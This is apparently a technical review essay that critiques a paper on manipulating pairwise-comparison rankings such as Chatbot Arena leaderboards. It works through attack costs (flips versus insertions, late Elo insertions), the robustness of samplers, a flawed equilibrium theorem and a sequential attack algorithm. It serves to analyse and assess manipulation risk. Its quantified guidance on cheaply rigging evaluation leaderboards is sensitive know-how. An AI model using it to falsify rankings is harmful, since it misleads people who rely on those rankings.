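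Ma and colleagues report a correlation of 0.999 between the original and altered counts for one simulated attack, which swapped the top two of ten items. They conclude that minor changes can produce any ranking the attacker wants. This goes beyond the evidence, because swapping neighbours at the top is one of the easiest targets, and a large change in one of ninety counts barely affects the correlation. The attack removed 40 of the leader's wins over the new winner, which anyone with a second copy of the data would see at once.

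### Eleven flips or twenty-one insertions

Neither attack minimizes the number of edits, so the effect of each edit is easier to see with a single pair. Suppose A leads B by 60 wins to 40. Flipping one of A's wins takes a win from A and gives it to B, which cuts the lead by two. Inserting a win for B or deleting a win for A cuts it by one.

| Edits used | Number needed | Result, A–B | Total change in counts | Largest change in one count |
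|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips only | 11 | 49–51 | 22 | 11 |
| Insertions only | 21 | 60–61 | 21 | 21 |
| Deletions only | 21 | 39–40 | 21 | 21 |

Ten flips, or twenty of either other edit, produce a tie. In general, reversing a lead of d takes d + 1 insertions but only about half as many flips.

The advantage of flipping depends on how the attacker is limited. Flips have no advantage over insertions under the 2021 attack's total budget b, because each flip counts twice. Under that attack's per-count limit l, an attacker with l = 11 can reverse the lead by flipping but not by inserting alone. Flips also leave the number of comparisons at 100, so a check of the total would not detect them, whereas 21 insertions raise it to 121.

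With more items, the value of an edit depends on how surprising it is. A Bradley-Terry fit makes each item's expected wins equal its actual wins, so an edit moves A's score by making the two differ. Let p be the model's probability that A beats B.

- Flipping an A win takes away one actual win and leaves A's expected wins unchanged, for a gap of 1.
- Inserting a B win adds a contest that A had probability p of winning, for a gap of p.
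- Deleting an A win removes one actual win and p expected wins, for a gap of 1 − p.

When A leads B 60–40, an insertion is therefore initially worth 0.6 of a flip and a deletion 0.4, and both approach one half as the lead shrinks. A fabricated upset is worth more. If A beats C nine times in ten, a false win for C lowers A 0.9 times as much as a flip would, though it raises C instead of B.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, also treat a flip as a deletion plus an insertion. They estimate each edit's influence on a Bradley-Terry fit, apply the most influential edits and refit. The table shows how many edits of each kind they needed to change the top-ranked item when the attacker chooses the winner of each inserted comparison. They capped the number of edits at 5% of the dataset.

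| Data | Comparisons | Flips | Deletions | Insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, sample of human votes | 57,477 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena LLM Judges | 49,938 | 6 | 9 | 21 |
| MT-Bench, human judgments of AI answers | 3,355 | 46 | 92 | no change |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 15 | 24 | 55 |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 25 | 50 | no change |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 12 | 179 | no change |

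Flips require the fewest edits on all seven datasets, but the blank entries for insertions overstate the difference. On Vision Arena, 25 flips have the same effect as 50 deletions, which is the ratio one would expect for an evenly matched pair. Around 50 insertions should also be enough, yet Oyarhoseini and colleagues found no change with nearly 1,500. The most likely explanation is their selection method, which ranks candidate edits in advance without refitting after each one. The figures show how many edits are enough, but a better search might need fewer.

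Deletion gets less attention as an attack, but it is a natural test of how fragile a ranking is. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) calls the top k places robust at level α if no removal of a fraction α of the comparisons would change which items hold them. The test uses an approximation to pick comparisons whose removal is likely to change the top k, removes them and refits the ranking. A change in the top k proves the ranking fragile, but finding no change doesn't prove it robust, because the approximation may have missed a set that would change it.

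Khosravi and Huo (2026) give the two-to-one rate a firmer basis than a worked example. In *Certified Corruption Budgets*, they calculate how many corrupted records a claim such as "A leads B" can withstand. If A wins a share ½ + δ of the comparisons, each new record lets the claim survive close to 2δ more forged records, but only δ more flipped ones. At 60–40, that is 0.2 and 0.1 per record, or 20 forgeries and 10 flips per hundred, the same numbers that would produce a tie. They show that no valid method can certify substantially more for independent outcomes without ties, and that a guarantee designed for forgeries fails almost surely, in the long run, against an attacker who sees votes and then flips them.

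Much of a flip's value comes from seeing the vote before changing it. Suppose A leads B by 60 votes to 40, and an attacker overwrites randomly chosen records with wins for B. On average, four in ten of those records already favour B, so each edit cuts the lead by 1.2 instead of 2, and a tie takes about 17 edits. Khosravi and Huo therefore put blind overwriting in the same class as insertion.

### When honest comparisons keep arriving

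If comparisons between A and B keep arriving at 60–40, A's lead over B grows by about 20 wins per hundred comparisons. To put B ahead, an online attacker who inserts comparisons must add more than one false comparison for every five honest ones, which is more than one sixth (0.2/1.2) of the combined total.

For any share p above one half, an attacker who inserts false comparisons needs more than 2p − 1 of them per honest one, or more than a fraction (2p − 1)/(2p) of the combined stream. An attacker who flips stored comparisons needs to flip more than a fraction p − ½ of them.

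| A's share of honest wins | Insertions per 100 honest comparisons | False share of the combined stream | Flips per 100 honest comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | more than 2 | 2% | more than 1 |
| 55% | more than 10 | 9% | more than 5 |
| 60% | more than 20 | 17% | more than 10 |
| 75% | more than 50 | 33% | more than 25 |
| 90% | more than 80 | 44% | more than 40 |

An attacker can reverse a close contest with few flips or few insertions. Reversing a lopsided one by insertion means supplying nearly half of the data, which is hard to hide even if each insertion is easy.

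The attacker also has to keep inserting comparisons to keep B ahead. Suppose the honest count is 60–40 for A, and the attacker inserts 21 comparisons for B and then stops. B leads by one, but after another hundred honest comparisons A would be about 19 ahead again. After 1,000 honest comparisons, the attacker needs about 201 insertions in total. An offline attacker waits for the final count and then makes about 101 flips.

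An attacker who doesn't know when collection will end may insert more comparisons than necessary, and how many more depends on what the attacker can see. An attacker who sees every comparison and can respond at once keeps B one win ahead. The only excess insertions are those that later honest wins for B make unnecessary. At 60–40, these average about two, however long the stream runs.

An attacker who can't see the comparisons needs more insertions. After 1,000 honest comparisons, A leads by 200 on average, with a standard deviation of about 31. To have a 95% chance of overtaking A, the attacker must commit to about 250 insertions in advance, and must also guess the length of the stream. If it runs to 1,500 comparisons, A's expected lead is 300 and those 250 insertions will probably fail.

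### Late insertions under Elo

All this assumes an aggregator that ignores order, such as a Bradley-Terry fit. A well-timed attack on an Elo ranking can be far cheaper.

Under Elo, a player who wins 60% of the time against an opponent should settle about 70 points ahead. Suppose K = 32 and A has this lead over B when an attacker inserts a false win for B. A's expected result was 0.6, so A loses 19.2 points, B gains 19.2 and the gap shrinks to 32 points. A second false win moves the gap by another 35 points, which puts B ahead by 3. Two insertions are enough to reverse the ranking whether the stream contains 100 honest comparisons or 100,000. Against a Bradley-Terry fit, the attacker would need about 21 insertions for 100 comparisons and about 20,000 for 100,000.

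The effect of early insertions, by contrast, fades. With K = 32, a false comparison loses half its effect after seven or eight further honest comparisons between A and B, and about 99% after fifty. An attacker who starts early must keep inserting false comparisons to maintain the effect. Knowing when collection ends therefore helps an attacker a great deal here, though it hardly matters to a well-informed attacker of a Bradley-Terry ranking.

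A smaller K makes late insertions less powerful. With K = 4, the same attack takes 16 insertions, and each keeps half its effect for about 60 comparisons. A large K also makes ratings unstable even when every vote is honest. By a rough calculation, at K = 32 chance alone would put B ahead about one time in six. Averaging over random orderings, as Arena used to do, removes the advantage of late insertion because a false vote is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence.

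Timing also matters offline. If an Elo system will replay a stored history, an attacker gains the most by altering the most recent games, since flipping an old result has almost no effect on the final ratings.

### Efficiency and access

Offline access gives an attacker more effect per edit on a Bradley-Terry ranking. In a close contest, a flip has roughly the same effect as two insertions, and the offline attacker can calculate the ratio from the final counts instead of predicting them. The 2021 attacker can also insert comparisons, although Ma and colleagues' example of already-played matches may suggest that an offline attacker only flips them. The offline attacker can therefore match anything an inserter does, usually with fewer edits.

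The case for the online route therefore has to depend on access. An attacker who can't write to the stored data can't flip comparisons at all, which matters more than the factor of two between a flip and an insertion. The comparison changes when insertions are hard to make, for example if every vote needs a verified account, or when the lead among honest votes is so large that the attacker would have to supply a third or more of the stream.

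## Whether random sampling keeps false comparisons out

A system that receives more comparisons than it can use may keep only a random sample. The two standard samplers ignore who won a comparison and who sent it, so they don't drop false comparisons more often than honest ones. If they did, an attacker would need a larger share of the stream.

### Two samplers

Bernoulli sampling keeps each arriving comparison with the same probability p, independently of the others. With p = 0.2, it keeps 200 of 1,000 comparisons on average.

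**Reservoir sampling** keeps a fixed number of comparisons, k. It stores the first k, then stores the i-th arrival with probability k/i, overwriting a randomly chosen stored comparison. With k = 100 and 1,000 arrivals, the first comparison is always stored but has a one in ten chance of surviving to the end, while the last has a one in ten chance of being stored. Every arrival has the same chance of ending up in the final sample, so submitting early or late makes no difference.

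If 150 of the 1,000 arrivals are false, about 15% of the sample will be false on average under either method. An attacker who watches the sampler might still push the sample away from this average.

To make this precise, let R be a set of possible comparisons, such as all wins for B over A. A sample is an ε-approximation of the stream if, for every R in some chosen family of sets,

| share of R in the stream − share of R in the sample | ≤ ε.

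A sampler is (ε, δ)-representative if its sample is an ε-approximation with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that every chosen share in the sample is within ten percentage points of its value in the stream.

### An attacker who watches the sample

Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, asked whether these samplers stay representative when an adversary sees the current sample before choosing each new arrival. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, class this demanding test as a white-box model, in which the adversary sees the algorithm's internal state as well as its output.

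For some kinds of data, an adversary who sees which items are kept can make the sample unrepresentative. Suppose the stream consists of numbers between 0 and 1, and the adversary first submits 0.5. If a Bernoulli sampler keeps it, the adversary moves to the upper half of the range, and otherwise to the lower half. The adversary then submits the midpoint of that half and repeats the process. Every new number is larger than all the kept ones and smaller than all the discarded ones, so the final sample consists of exactly the smallest numbers in the stream, and its median is far from the true median.

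This attack needs an enormous number of distinct values because the range halves at every step. Even in a version that needs fewer, Ben-Eliezer and Yogev's proof requires at least about 10¹²⁴ possible values for a stream of 1,000 elements. A ranking of ten items has only 90 possible comparisons, one for each ordered pair.

For small sets of values, their main theorem is good news for the sampler. Write |R| for the number of sets whose shares the sample must preserve, and T for the length of the stream. Whatever the adversary does, the samplers are (ε, δ)-representative if

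- Bernoulli: p ≥ 10 · (ln |R| + ln(4/δ)) / (ε²T)
- Reservoir: k ≥ 2 · (ln |R| + ln(2/δ)) / ε²

The proof for Bernoulli sampling uses a running score for each set. When the adversary submits a comparison from the set, the score rises by 1/p − 1 if the sampler keeps it and falls by 1 if not. With p = 0.1, the score rises by 9 one time in ten and falls by 1 the other nine times, so the average change is zero whatever has happened before. The adversary therefore can't give the score an upward drift by choosing what to submit. Such a score is called a martingale, and a standard inequality limits how far it is likely to stray from zero. The ln |R| term comes from applying the inequality to every set at once.

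*Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) later replaced ln |R| with the Littlestone dimension, a measure of how many mistakes a good learner can be forced to make when predicting, one element at a time, whether each belongs to an unknown set in R. If each set contains a single ordered pair, this dimension is 1, however many items there are. Ranking more items therefore does not require a larger sample for this purpose, up to a constant factor.

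### The same theorem from the attacker's side

Ben-Eliezer and Yogev compare the sample with the whole stream, including everything the adversary put into it. Ma and colleagues point out that a sample that represents the stream faithfully also helps the attacker, and they call the samplers an "accomplice" of the manipulator. If a fifth of the comparisons in the stream are false, roughly a fifth of those that a representative sampler adds to the comparison graph will be false too.

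Their Theorem 2 gives conditions under which a sampler is (ε, δ)-representative with respect to C′, the mixed source of honest and false comparisons. In these conditions, n is the number of items, |C′| is the size of the mixed source, and c is an unspecified constant.

| Stream | Bernoulli sampling, p at least | Reservoir sampling, k at least |
|---|---|---|
| Static | c · (log n(n − 1) + ln(1/δ)) / (ε²T) | c · (log n(n − 1) + ln(1/δ)) / ε² |
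| Dynamic | 10 · (ln \|C′\| + ln(4/δ)) / (ε²T) | 10 · (ln \|C′\| + ln(2/δ)) / ε² |

A stream is static if each honest comparison is independent of what came before, and dynamic if the honest comparisons depend on it. This definition leaves out the attacker, who can make the stream adaptive by watching the sample and reacting to it, even if every honest judge votes independently. The classical results behind the static bound assume that nobody reacts, so the dynamic bound is safer for any online attack.

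The paper's definition has a more basic problem in its wording. It compares the share of C′ in the stream with the share of C′ in the sample, but every comparison in both comes from C′. Both shares are therefore always 1, so a sampler that kept a single comparison would pass.

The theorem becomes informative if R is the set of the attacker's comparisons, or each ordered pair in turn. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev's result covers both. If each arriving comparison carried a label showing who made it, the sampler would ignore the label, so the bound would still hold. Sampling therefore preserves the attacker's share, although the proof has to come from the earlier paper.

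### How large the sample has to be

Take ten items, so 90 ordered pairs, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The dynamic reservoir bound in Theorem 2 is

10 · (ln 90 + ln 40) / 0.01 ≈ 8,200.

That is eleven times the 744 comparisons in Ma and colleagues' simulation, but the constant of 10 in their final statement is too large. The reservoir constant is 2 in the original theorem, in Woodruff and Zhou's restatement of the underlying lemma, and in the lemma in Ma and colleagues' own proof. The 10 is probably a slip carried over from the Bernoulli case, and it makes the condition stricter than necessary but not false. With a constant of 2, about 1,640 comparisons are enough.

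The original theorem uses the logarithm of the number of sets whose shares the sample must preserve, not of the number of possible comparisons. The two numbers are equal only if each set is a single ordered pair.

| Shares to preserve within 0.1 | Reservoir size | Bernoulli, average number kept |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's share of all comparisons | 738 | 4,382 |
| The share of each of the 90 ordered pairs | 1,638 | 8,882 |
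| The share of every possible group of ordered pairs | 13,214 | 66,765 |

None of these numbers depends on the length of the stream. A reservoir of 738 is enough for the attacker's share whether ten thousand or ten million comparisons arrive. The simulation's 744 comparisons slightly exceed that size, but it used no sampler, so no comparisons were discarded.

An error of 0.1 is far too large for individual pairs. Each of the 90 pairs makes up 1.1% of the stream on average, so a typical pair could be missing from the sample entirely and the guarantee would still hold. Preserving every pair's share to within a tenth of that average would take a reservoir of about 13 million comparisons. This is a worst-case figure, and a much smaller sample would usually be enough. For one average pair in a long stream fixed in advance, a sample of about 36,000 comparisons gives that accuracy roughly 95% of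 the time.

These guarantees apply at the end of the stream. If the operator publishes rankings during collection, the sample has to be representative throughout. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev show that a slightly larger reservoir achieves this. Bernoulli sampling cannot guarantee it, because it may discard the first comparison and leave the sample empty.

### From a faithful sample to the target ranking

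Random sampling reproduces the distribution of its source, so the attacker's success depends on the mix of true and false comparisons in that source. Ma and colleagues reason that once the mixed source follows the distribution the attacker wants, the sample will lead the aggregator to the target ranking. That is plausible for a large enough sample, but the sampling theorem doesn't show that the attacker can make the source follow that distribution.

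If A leads B 60–40 among honest comparisons, an attacker who inserts wins for B must supply more than one sixth of the combined stream to put B ahead, with or without random sampling. If only a tenth of the stream is false, A wins 54% of the comparisons, and a random sample will tend to keep A ahead. Once the false share passes one sixth, a random sample will tend to put B ahead.

The guarantee must also be tight enough to show whether A or B leads. With ε = 0.1, A's 54% could appear in the sample as anything from 44% to 64%. The reservoir bound requires about 4,600 comparisons between A and B alone to keep the error below four points with 95% confidence.

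In a small stream, random sampling can foil an attack that uses the minimum number of insertions. If A leads B 60–40 after 100 honest comparisons, 21 insertions put B one win ahead. But if a Bernoulli sampler then keeps each comparison with probability one half, B leads in the sample only about half the time. An attacker who can't see the sample needs about 40 insertions to be 95% sure of success. In a stream of 10,000 honest comparisons with the same 60–40 split, the attacker needs about 2,180 insertions for the same certainty, only 9% more than the minimum of 2,001.

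Random sampling can also help the attacker. In the smaller stream, 15 insertions would leave A ahead if the system kept every comparison, but with sampling B comes out ahead nearly three times in ten. An attacker who can see the sample can keep inserting comparisons until B leads in it. Ma and colleagues note that an attacker can keep trying when a sampler rejects false comparisons. Partly for this reason, they leave the sampler out of their experiments, which therefore do not test Theorem 2.

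### The game between ranker and attacker

Ma and colleagues also describe the contest as a distributionally robust game. In such a game, players don't know the exact probabilities that affect their results, so each considers a set of possible distributions, called an ambiguity set, and prepares for the worst one.

Gangwani and Sinha (2026) illustrate the effect of this caution in *Distributionally Robust Games via Coherent Risk Measures*. Against one of the opponent's moves, a player's first action gives a payoff of 1 in state A and 0 in state B, and the second action does the reverse. The player knows only that the probability of state A is between 0.3 and 0.7. Either action alone guarantees an expected payoff of only 0.3, but choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees 0.5.

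In the ranking game, the players are the ranker, who wants to preserve the original order, and the attacker, who wants the target ranking. Each player r chooses how many comparisons of each kind to supply, so with ten items an action aᵣ is a list of 90 whole numbers. The player's loss fᵣ measures how far the result is from the ranking πᵣ that the player wants. It also depends on the opponent's action a₋ᵣ and the uncertain comparison counts w. Player r solves

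minimise over aᵣ: the largest value, over all distributions P in the ambiguity set, of E[ fᵣ(aᵣ, a₋ᵣ, πᵣ, w) ].

Theorem 1 states that the game has a Nash equilibrium, with each player judging actions by this worst-case loss, under three conditions:

- Each player's loss is convex in that player's own action, which roughly means that it curves upwards.
- All expected losses are finite.
- Each ambiguity set is weakly compact, a technical condition which ensures that sequences of distributions in the set have limits there.

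The proof adds up the players' worst-case losses and defines the set of best replies to each pair of actions. An equilibrium is a pair that is a best reply to itself. The proof shows that such a pair exists by using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which John Nash used for ordinary games.

Kakutani's theorem requires the set of available actions to be convex, meaning that any point between two actions is also an action, and compact, which here means closed and bounded. The set of lists of whole numbers is not convex, because a point between two lists can include a fractional number of comparisons, which nobody can submit. It is also not compact, because the game puts no upper limit on the counts.

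Both gaps matter. Suppose the ranker wants to supply exactly one more win for A than the attacker supplies for B, and the attacker wants to supply exactly one more win for B than the ranker supplies for A. If each player's loss is the squared distance from their goal, all three conditions hold, but there is no equilibrium because the two goals can't both be met.

Limiting the counts doesn't fix the problem by itself. Suppose the ranker and the attacker can each submit either zero comparisons or one, again with squared losses. The ranker wants to match the attacker's number and the attacker wants to differ, so one of them would always rather switch. If they could submit fractions, both could choose one half and neither would want to switch.

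Theorem 1 is therefore false as stated, but a corrected version should be provable. With limited counts, each player has finitely many actions and can choose among them at random. Gangwani and Sinha use earlier results to show that equilibria exist in finite games of this kind for several common ambiguity sets. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) uses an extension of Kakutani's theorem to prove a related result for players who choose at random and are unsure of their opponents' strategies. Ma and colleagues cite the framework in *Distributionally robust equilibrium for continuous games*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, but that framework is for continuous games, and the counts are whole numbers.

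Even a repaired theorem would not show that the attacker wins. Ma and colleagues write that the existence of an equilibrium "guarantees the possibility of sequential manipulation", but some equilibria could leave the original order intact. They acknowledge that they still need to determine which side an equilibrium favours. They find this too difficult to analyse directly, so they study the sampler instead and suggest that the mixed source could be an equilibrium that favours the attacker. Theorem 2 can't establish this because it doesn't involve either player's losses.

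However, an attack can succeed without an equilibrium. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the ranker often doesn't know an attacker exists. A game is a poor model of a ranker who isn't responding to the attack. The attacker then has to work out which comparisons to add to an undefended stream.

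## How a sequential attacker chooses comparisons and decides when to stop

Ma and colleagues let the attacker fabricate comparisons one at a time. Whenever a new honest comparison becomes visible, the attacker goes through a loop:

1. Update the table of counts.
2. Estimate the items' scores from the counts by maximum likelihood, considering only scores in a set built around the target.
3. Give each possible comparison a probability. With ten items there are 90 of them.
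4. Draw one comparison with those probabilities and insert it.
5. Stop if the evidence for the resulting order is strong enough. Otherwise return to step 1.

Stopping ends one batch of insertions, and the next honest comparison starts another.

Most of the method for choosing comparisons and deciding when to stop comes from the design of experiments. Chen, Chen and Li (2017), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Design for Rank Aggregation*, ask how someone who wants an accurate ranking should spend money on judges. Their experimenter picks a pair and an honest judge says which item is better. The experimenter pays for each answer and then decides whether to buy another. Ma and colleagues keep the mathematics but replace the judge with the attacker, who picks the winner as well as the pair. This change matters because much of the original design exists to find out something the experimenter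 doesn't know.

### The price of an insertion

The attacker wants to minimise the expected value of

(number of pairs ranked against the target) + χ · (number of insertions).

The constant χ is the penalty for each insertion. If χ is 0.01, an insertion is worth making when it lowers the expected number of misordered pairs by more than 0.01. Ma and colleagues include a penalty because many insertions would alert the ranker. A fixed penalty represents that risk crudely, since 500 votes in an hour look more suspicious than 500 in a year.

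The objective weighs all pairs equally, as Kendall's tau does, so it also differs slightly from the attacker's stated goal of making one item win.

### When to stop

The stopping rules compare two explanations of the data. For each pair, let

Δᵢⱼ = (best log-likelihood with i at or above j) − (best log-likelihood with j at or above i).

Suppose A and B are the only items and A has won 60 of their 100 comparisons. The best-fitting model with A on top gives A a 60% chance of winning each comparison. The best-fitting model with B at or above A is a tie, which gives A a 50% chance. The data are 7.5 times as likely under the first model as under the second, so Δ is ln 7.5, or about 2.0.

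The attacker compares the size of Δ, ignoring its sign, with the threshold

z = |ln χ| + |ln χ|^(1−α),

where α is a constant between 0 and 1. With χ = 0.01 and α = ½, z is 6.75, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 855 to one. One rule stops when even the least certain pair reaches z. The other stops when

Σ e^(−|Δᵢⱼ|) ≤ e^(−z).

Chen and colleagues explain that each term in the sum roughly approximates the probability that the data are misleading about one pair, so the sum approximates the expected number of misordered pairs. It makes sense to stop collecting comparisons once that number falls below the cost of one more. The sum rule never stops earlier than the rule based on the least certain pair, and with 90 ordered pairs its threshold for that pair is at most 4.5 higher.

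This stopping rule suits an experimenter better than an attacker. An experimenter needs a wide margin to be confident about which item is better, whereas the attacker already knows which item should win and only needs it to be ahead when collection closes. If A leads B by 6–4, three false wins for B put it ahead at 7–6. With the threshold of 6.75, the attacker would insert 23 in total, for a record of 27–6.

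A margin protects B against later honest comparisons, but the likelihood ratio doesn't measure how large that margin needs to be. If honest judges continue to favour A by 60–40, B's lead of 21 lasts for about 105 more comparisons on average. Whether that is enough depends on how long collection continues.

Ignoring the sign of Δ causes a more serious problem, because a 27–6 record in A's favour gives the same |Δ| as one in B's favour. If honest judges have already put A far ahead, an attacker following the rule stops before inserting anything. Only the restriction on scores in step 2 can prevent this.

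### Which comparison to insert

The choice of comparison depends on how well it separates the current estimate from other orders. Suppose the estimate gives i a probability g of beating j, and some alternative set of scores gives it a probability h. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is

d = g · ln(g/h) + (1 − g) · ln((1 − g)/(1 − h)).

If the estimate is right, d is the average amount by which one comparison of i and j raises the log-likelihood of the estimate relative to the alternative. It is zero when the estimate and the alternative give the same probability that i beats j, and it grows as the difference between those probabilities grows.

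Writing λᵢⱼ for the probability of choosing each pair, the rule solves

D = maximum over λ of the minimum, over all scores with a different order, of Σ λᵢⱼ · dᵢⱼ.

For each λ, the minimum is attained at the rival order that is hardest to rule out. The maximum is attained at the λ that does best in this hardest case.

The thirty-comparison example shows how one step works. Its fitted scores are 0.52 for A, 0.34 for B and 0.14 for C. The attacker wants the order B, A, C, and so sets target scores of 0.52 for B, 0.34 for A and 0.14 for C. For simplicity, we assume the estimate in step 2 equals these target scores.

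Any different order must rank A at least as high as B, or C at least as high as A. The table shows how well three mixes of comparisons separate the estimate from the closest scores that meet each of these conditions.

| Share on A–B, A–C, B–C | Against "A at or above B" | Against "C at or above A" | Guaranteed separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.022 | 0 | 0 |
| One third each | 0.010 | 0.043 | 0.010 |
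| 80%, 20%, 0% | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Comparing only A and B reveals nothing about C, while an even split uses too many comparisons on pairs that are already easy to separate. The 80–20 mix balances these two risks, and no other mix does much better. The attacker therefore draws the pair A–B most of the time. In this step, the attacker draws that pair and inserts a win for B, which changes A's record against B from 6–4 to 6–5. On that record alone, the likelihood ratio still favours A slightly, at 1.05 to one, so the loop continues.

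About a fifth of the inserted comparisons have A beating C, and these hurt the attack. Honest judges already place A above C by 8–2, and every extra win for A makes it harder for B to overtake A. The rule still adds these comparisons because it uses only the estimated scores and doesn't directly account for how strongly the existing counts support each part of the order.

The example also leaves out an ambiguity about which item wins. In Chen and colleagues' design, d includes both outcomes because the judge may give either answer. Ma and colleagues' main formula keeps only the term for "i beats j", while the algorithm in their supplement keeps both. One term alone doesn't measure separation, since it can be negative, as when g is 0.6 and h is 0.9, which gives −0.24. With both terms, d is the same for "i beats j" and "j beats i", so it can't determine the winner. The example uses both terms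 and takes the winner from the target order, which is probably what Ma and colleagues intend.

Chen and colleagues also have the experimenter ignore λ with a small probability p and pick a pair at random, because an experimenter who always relies on the current estimate may never discover that it is wrong. Ma and colleagues keep this step. But an attacker learns nothing from an outcome they made up, and an ordered pair picked at random contradicts the target half the time.

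### Where the target comes in

Neither the stopping rule nor the max-min rule mentions the target. It enters only through the set of scores that the attacker considers in step 2, which Ma and colleagues define as a ball around the target scores θ′:

Σ (θᵢ − θ′ᵢ)² ≤ β, with positive scores that sum to one.

The right size for this ball is hard to find. In the three-item example, if β is below 0.016, every set of scores in the ball has the order B, A, C, so the max-min rule and the stopping rule have no rival order to use. A larger ball includes scores with A above B, and the honest data pull the estimate towards them. By β = 0.03, the estimate ranks A first, and the attacker would then reinforce A's lead.

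One solution is to keep the estimate close to the target but compare it with orders outside the ball, as the worked example does. Ma and colleagues' implementation presumably does something similar, since the method usually puts the target item first in their tests.

### Optimality as insertions become free

A policy is asymptotically optimal if its risk, divided by the lowest achievable risk, tends to 1 as χ tends to zero. Ma and colleagues state this for an attacker with complete knowledge, in three theorems that closely follow Chen and colleagues:

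- No policy can have a risk much below χ|ln χ|/D, averaged over the possible scores.
- Their policy needs at most about |ln χ|/D insertions on average.
- The expected number of misordered pairs at the end is at most of order χ, which is negligible next to χ|ln χ|.

In the example, where D is about 0.018, these formulas give little information about a small attack. Doing nothing has a risk of 1, because one pair is in the wrong order. If collection closes right after four false wins for B over A, the result is the whole target order, so the risk of adding them is 4χ.

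| Price χ | Insertions, \|ln χ\|/D | Risk of the policy | Risk of four false wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 250 | 2.5 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | about 380 | 0.38 | 0.004 |
| 0.000001 | about 760 | 0.0008 | 0.000004 |

At a penalty of 0.01 per insertion, making the supposedly optimal number of insertions is worse for the attacker than leaving the ranking alone. At every penalty in the table, four insertions give the attacker a better result than the theorem's approximate minimum.

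This is possible because the theorems address a different problem, which is to work out the order of the scores in a single Bradley-Terry model. Their proofs assume that every comparison is a random outcome of that model and that the scores come from a prior the attacker specifies. In an attack, honest comparisons follow other scores and the attacker chooses the false outcomes, so the lower bound doesn't apply. The formula |ln χ|/D also omits the size of the honest lead, which largely determines how many insertions a reversal takes.

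Even for the experimenter's problem, χ must be extremely small before the threshold z is close to |ln χ|. With α = ½ and χ = 10⁻⁶, z is still 27% above |ln χ|, and bringing it within 1% would require χ = e^(−10,000). The theorems also require p to shrink more slowly than 1/√|ln χ|, which is 0.27 when χ = 10⁻⁶. If the constant multiplying this rate is one, more than a quarter of the insertions would be random.

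Ma and colleagues defend the limit by arguing that an attack costs very little compared with the profit from a successful one. That may be true of money, but the theory does not include a cap on the number of comparisons. An attacker who can submit only five before someone notices has such a cap, and a larger profit does not raise it.

The theorems also exclude the ball. They require the attacker's set to contain scores for every possible order, with a gap between different orders so that no scores are tied. A ball that contains two orders also contains a tie between them. Chen and colleagues give an example of a set that qualifies, in which every pair of scores differs by at least some fixed amount. Both papers note that the method can run without these conditions, but the guarantee then doesn't apply.

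### When the attacker sees only part of the stream

For an attacker with incomplete knowledge, Ma and colleagues replace the maximum likelihood estimate with one meant to be cautious. They divide each observed count by M, the number of comparisons the attacker has seen, to get a share pᵢⱼ. They allow the true shares to lie anywhere within a Wasserstein distance of the observed shares, set by γ. The attacker is supposed to judge each set of scores by the worst shares in that range, then choose the set that does best.

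The formula does the opposite. The attacker is maximising a log-likelihood, so the worst shares are those that make it lowest, but Ma and colleagues take the supremum, which is the highest. Their proof follows the supremum through and arrives at

Σ pᵢⱼ ln gᵢⱼ + √γ · √( Σ (ln gᵢⱼ)² ),

where gᵢⱼ is the model's probability that i beats j. The added term is smallest when all scores are equal and grows as they move apart, so it favours exaggerated differences between items. It is an optimistic estimate.

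Theorem 3, which this proof is meant to establish, gives a different formula:

Σ pᵢⱼ ln gᵢⱼ + √γ · Σ ln gᵢⱼ = Σ (pᵢⱼ + √γ) · ln gᵢⱼ.

This formula is conservative because it gives the lowest log-likelihood possible when each share can move up or down by as much as √γ, independently of the others. Every ln gᵢⱼ is negative, so the minimum comes from raising every share by the full √γ. The theorem therefore describes a real worst case, though a different one from the worst case in the proof.

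The result is simpler than its derivation suggests. Adding √γ to every share is the same as adding M√γ imaginary wins to every count, in both directions. Statisticians call such additions pseudo-counts. In the thirty-comparison example, √γ = 0.1 adds three wins everywhere:

| Pair | Observed | With pseudo-counts |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 6–4 | 9–7 |
| B–C | 7–3 | 10–6 |
| A–C | 8–2 | 11–5 |

Without the restriction to the ball, the fitted scores move from 0.52, 0.34 and 0.14 to about 0.45, 0.35 and 0.21, which keeps the order but brings the scores closer together. Ordinary pseudo-counts matter less as data accumulate, but the ones here grow with M, so their influence does not fade unless the attacker reduces γ. With 744 comparisons of ten items, even √γ = 0.01 adds about 670 imaginary comparisons.

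Pseudo-counts pull the estimated scores together, which is a cautious way to estimate the items' quality but not to plan an attack. Suppose A leads B by 60–40 and the attacker sees 80% of the comparisons, in the same proportions, as 48–32. Reversing the visible lead takes 17 insertions, while reversing the real one takes 21. A cautious attacker would insert more to allow for the unseen comparisons, but the pseudo-counts make A's advantage look smaller than it is.

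The stopping rules also fail when the attacker works with shares. When the shares sum to one, the two log-likelihoods in Δ can't differ by more than ln 2, or about 0.69, as long as the attacker's set includes equal scores. The threshold at a penalty of 0.01 is 6.75, so the attacker would never stop. Multiplying by M again would fix this. Ma and colleagues avoid the problem in their experiments by inserting a fixed number of comparisons per turn, so they don't test any of their stopping rules.

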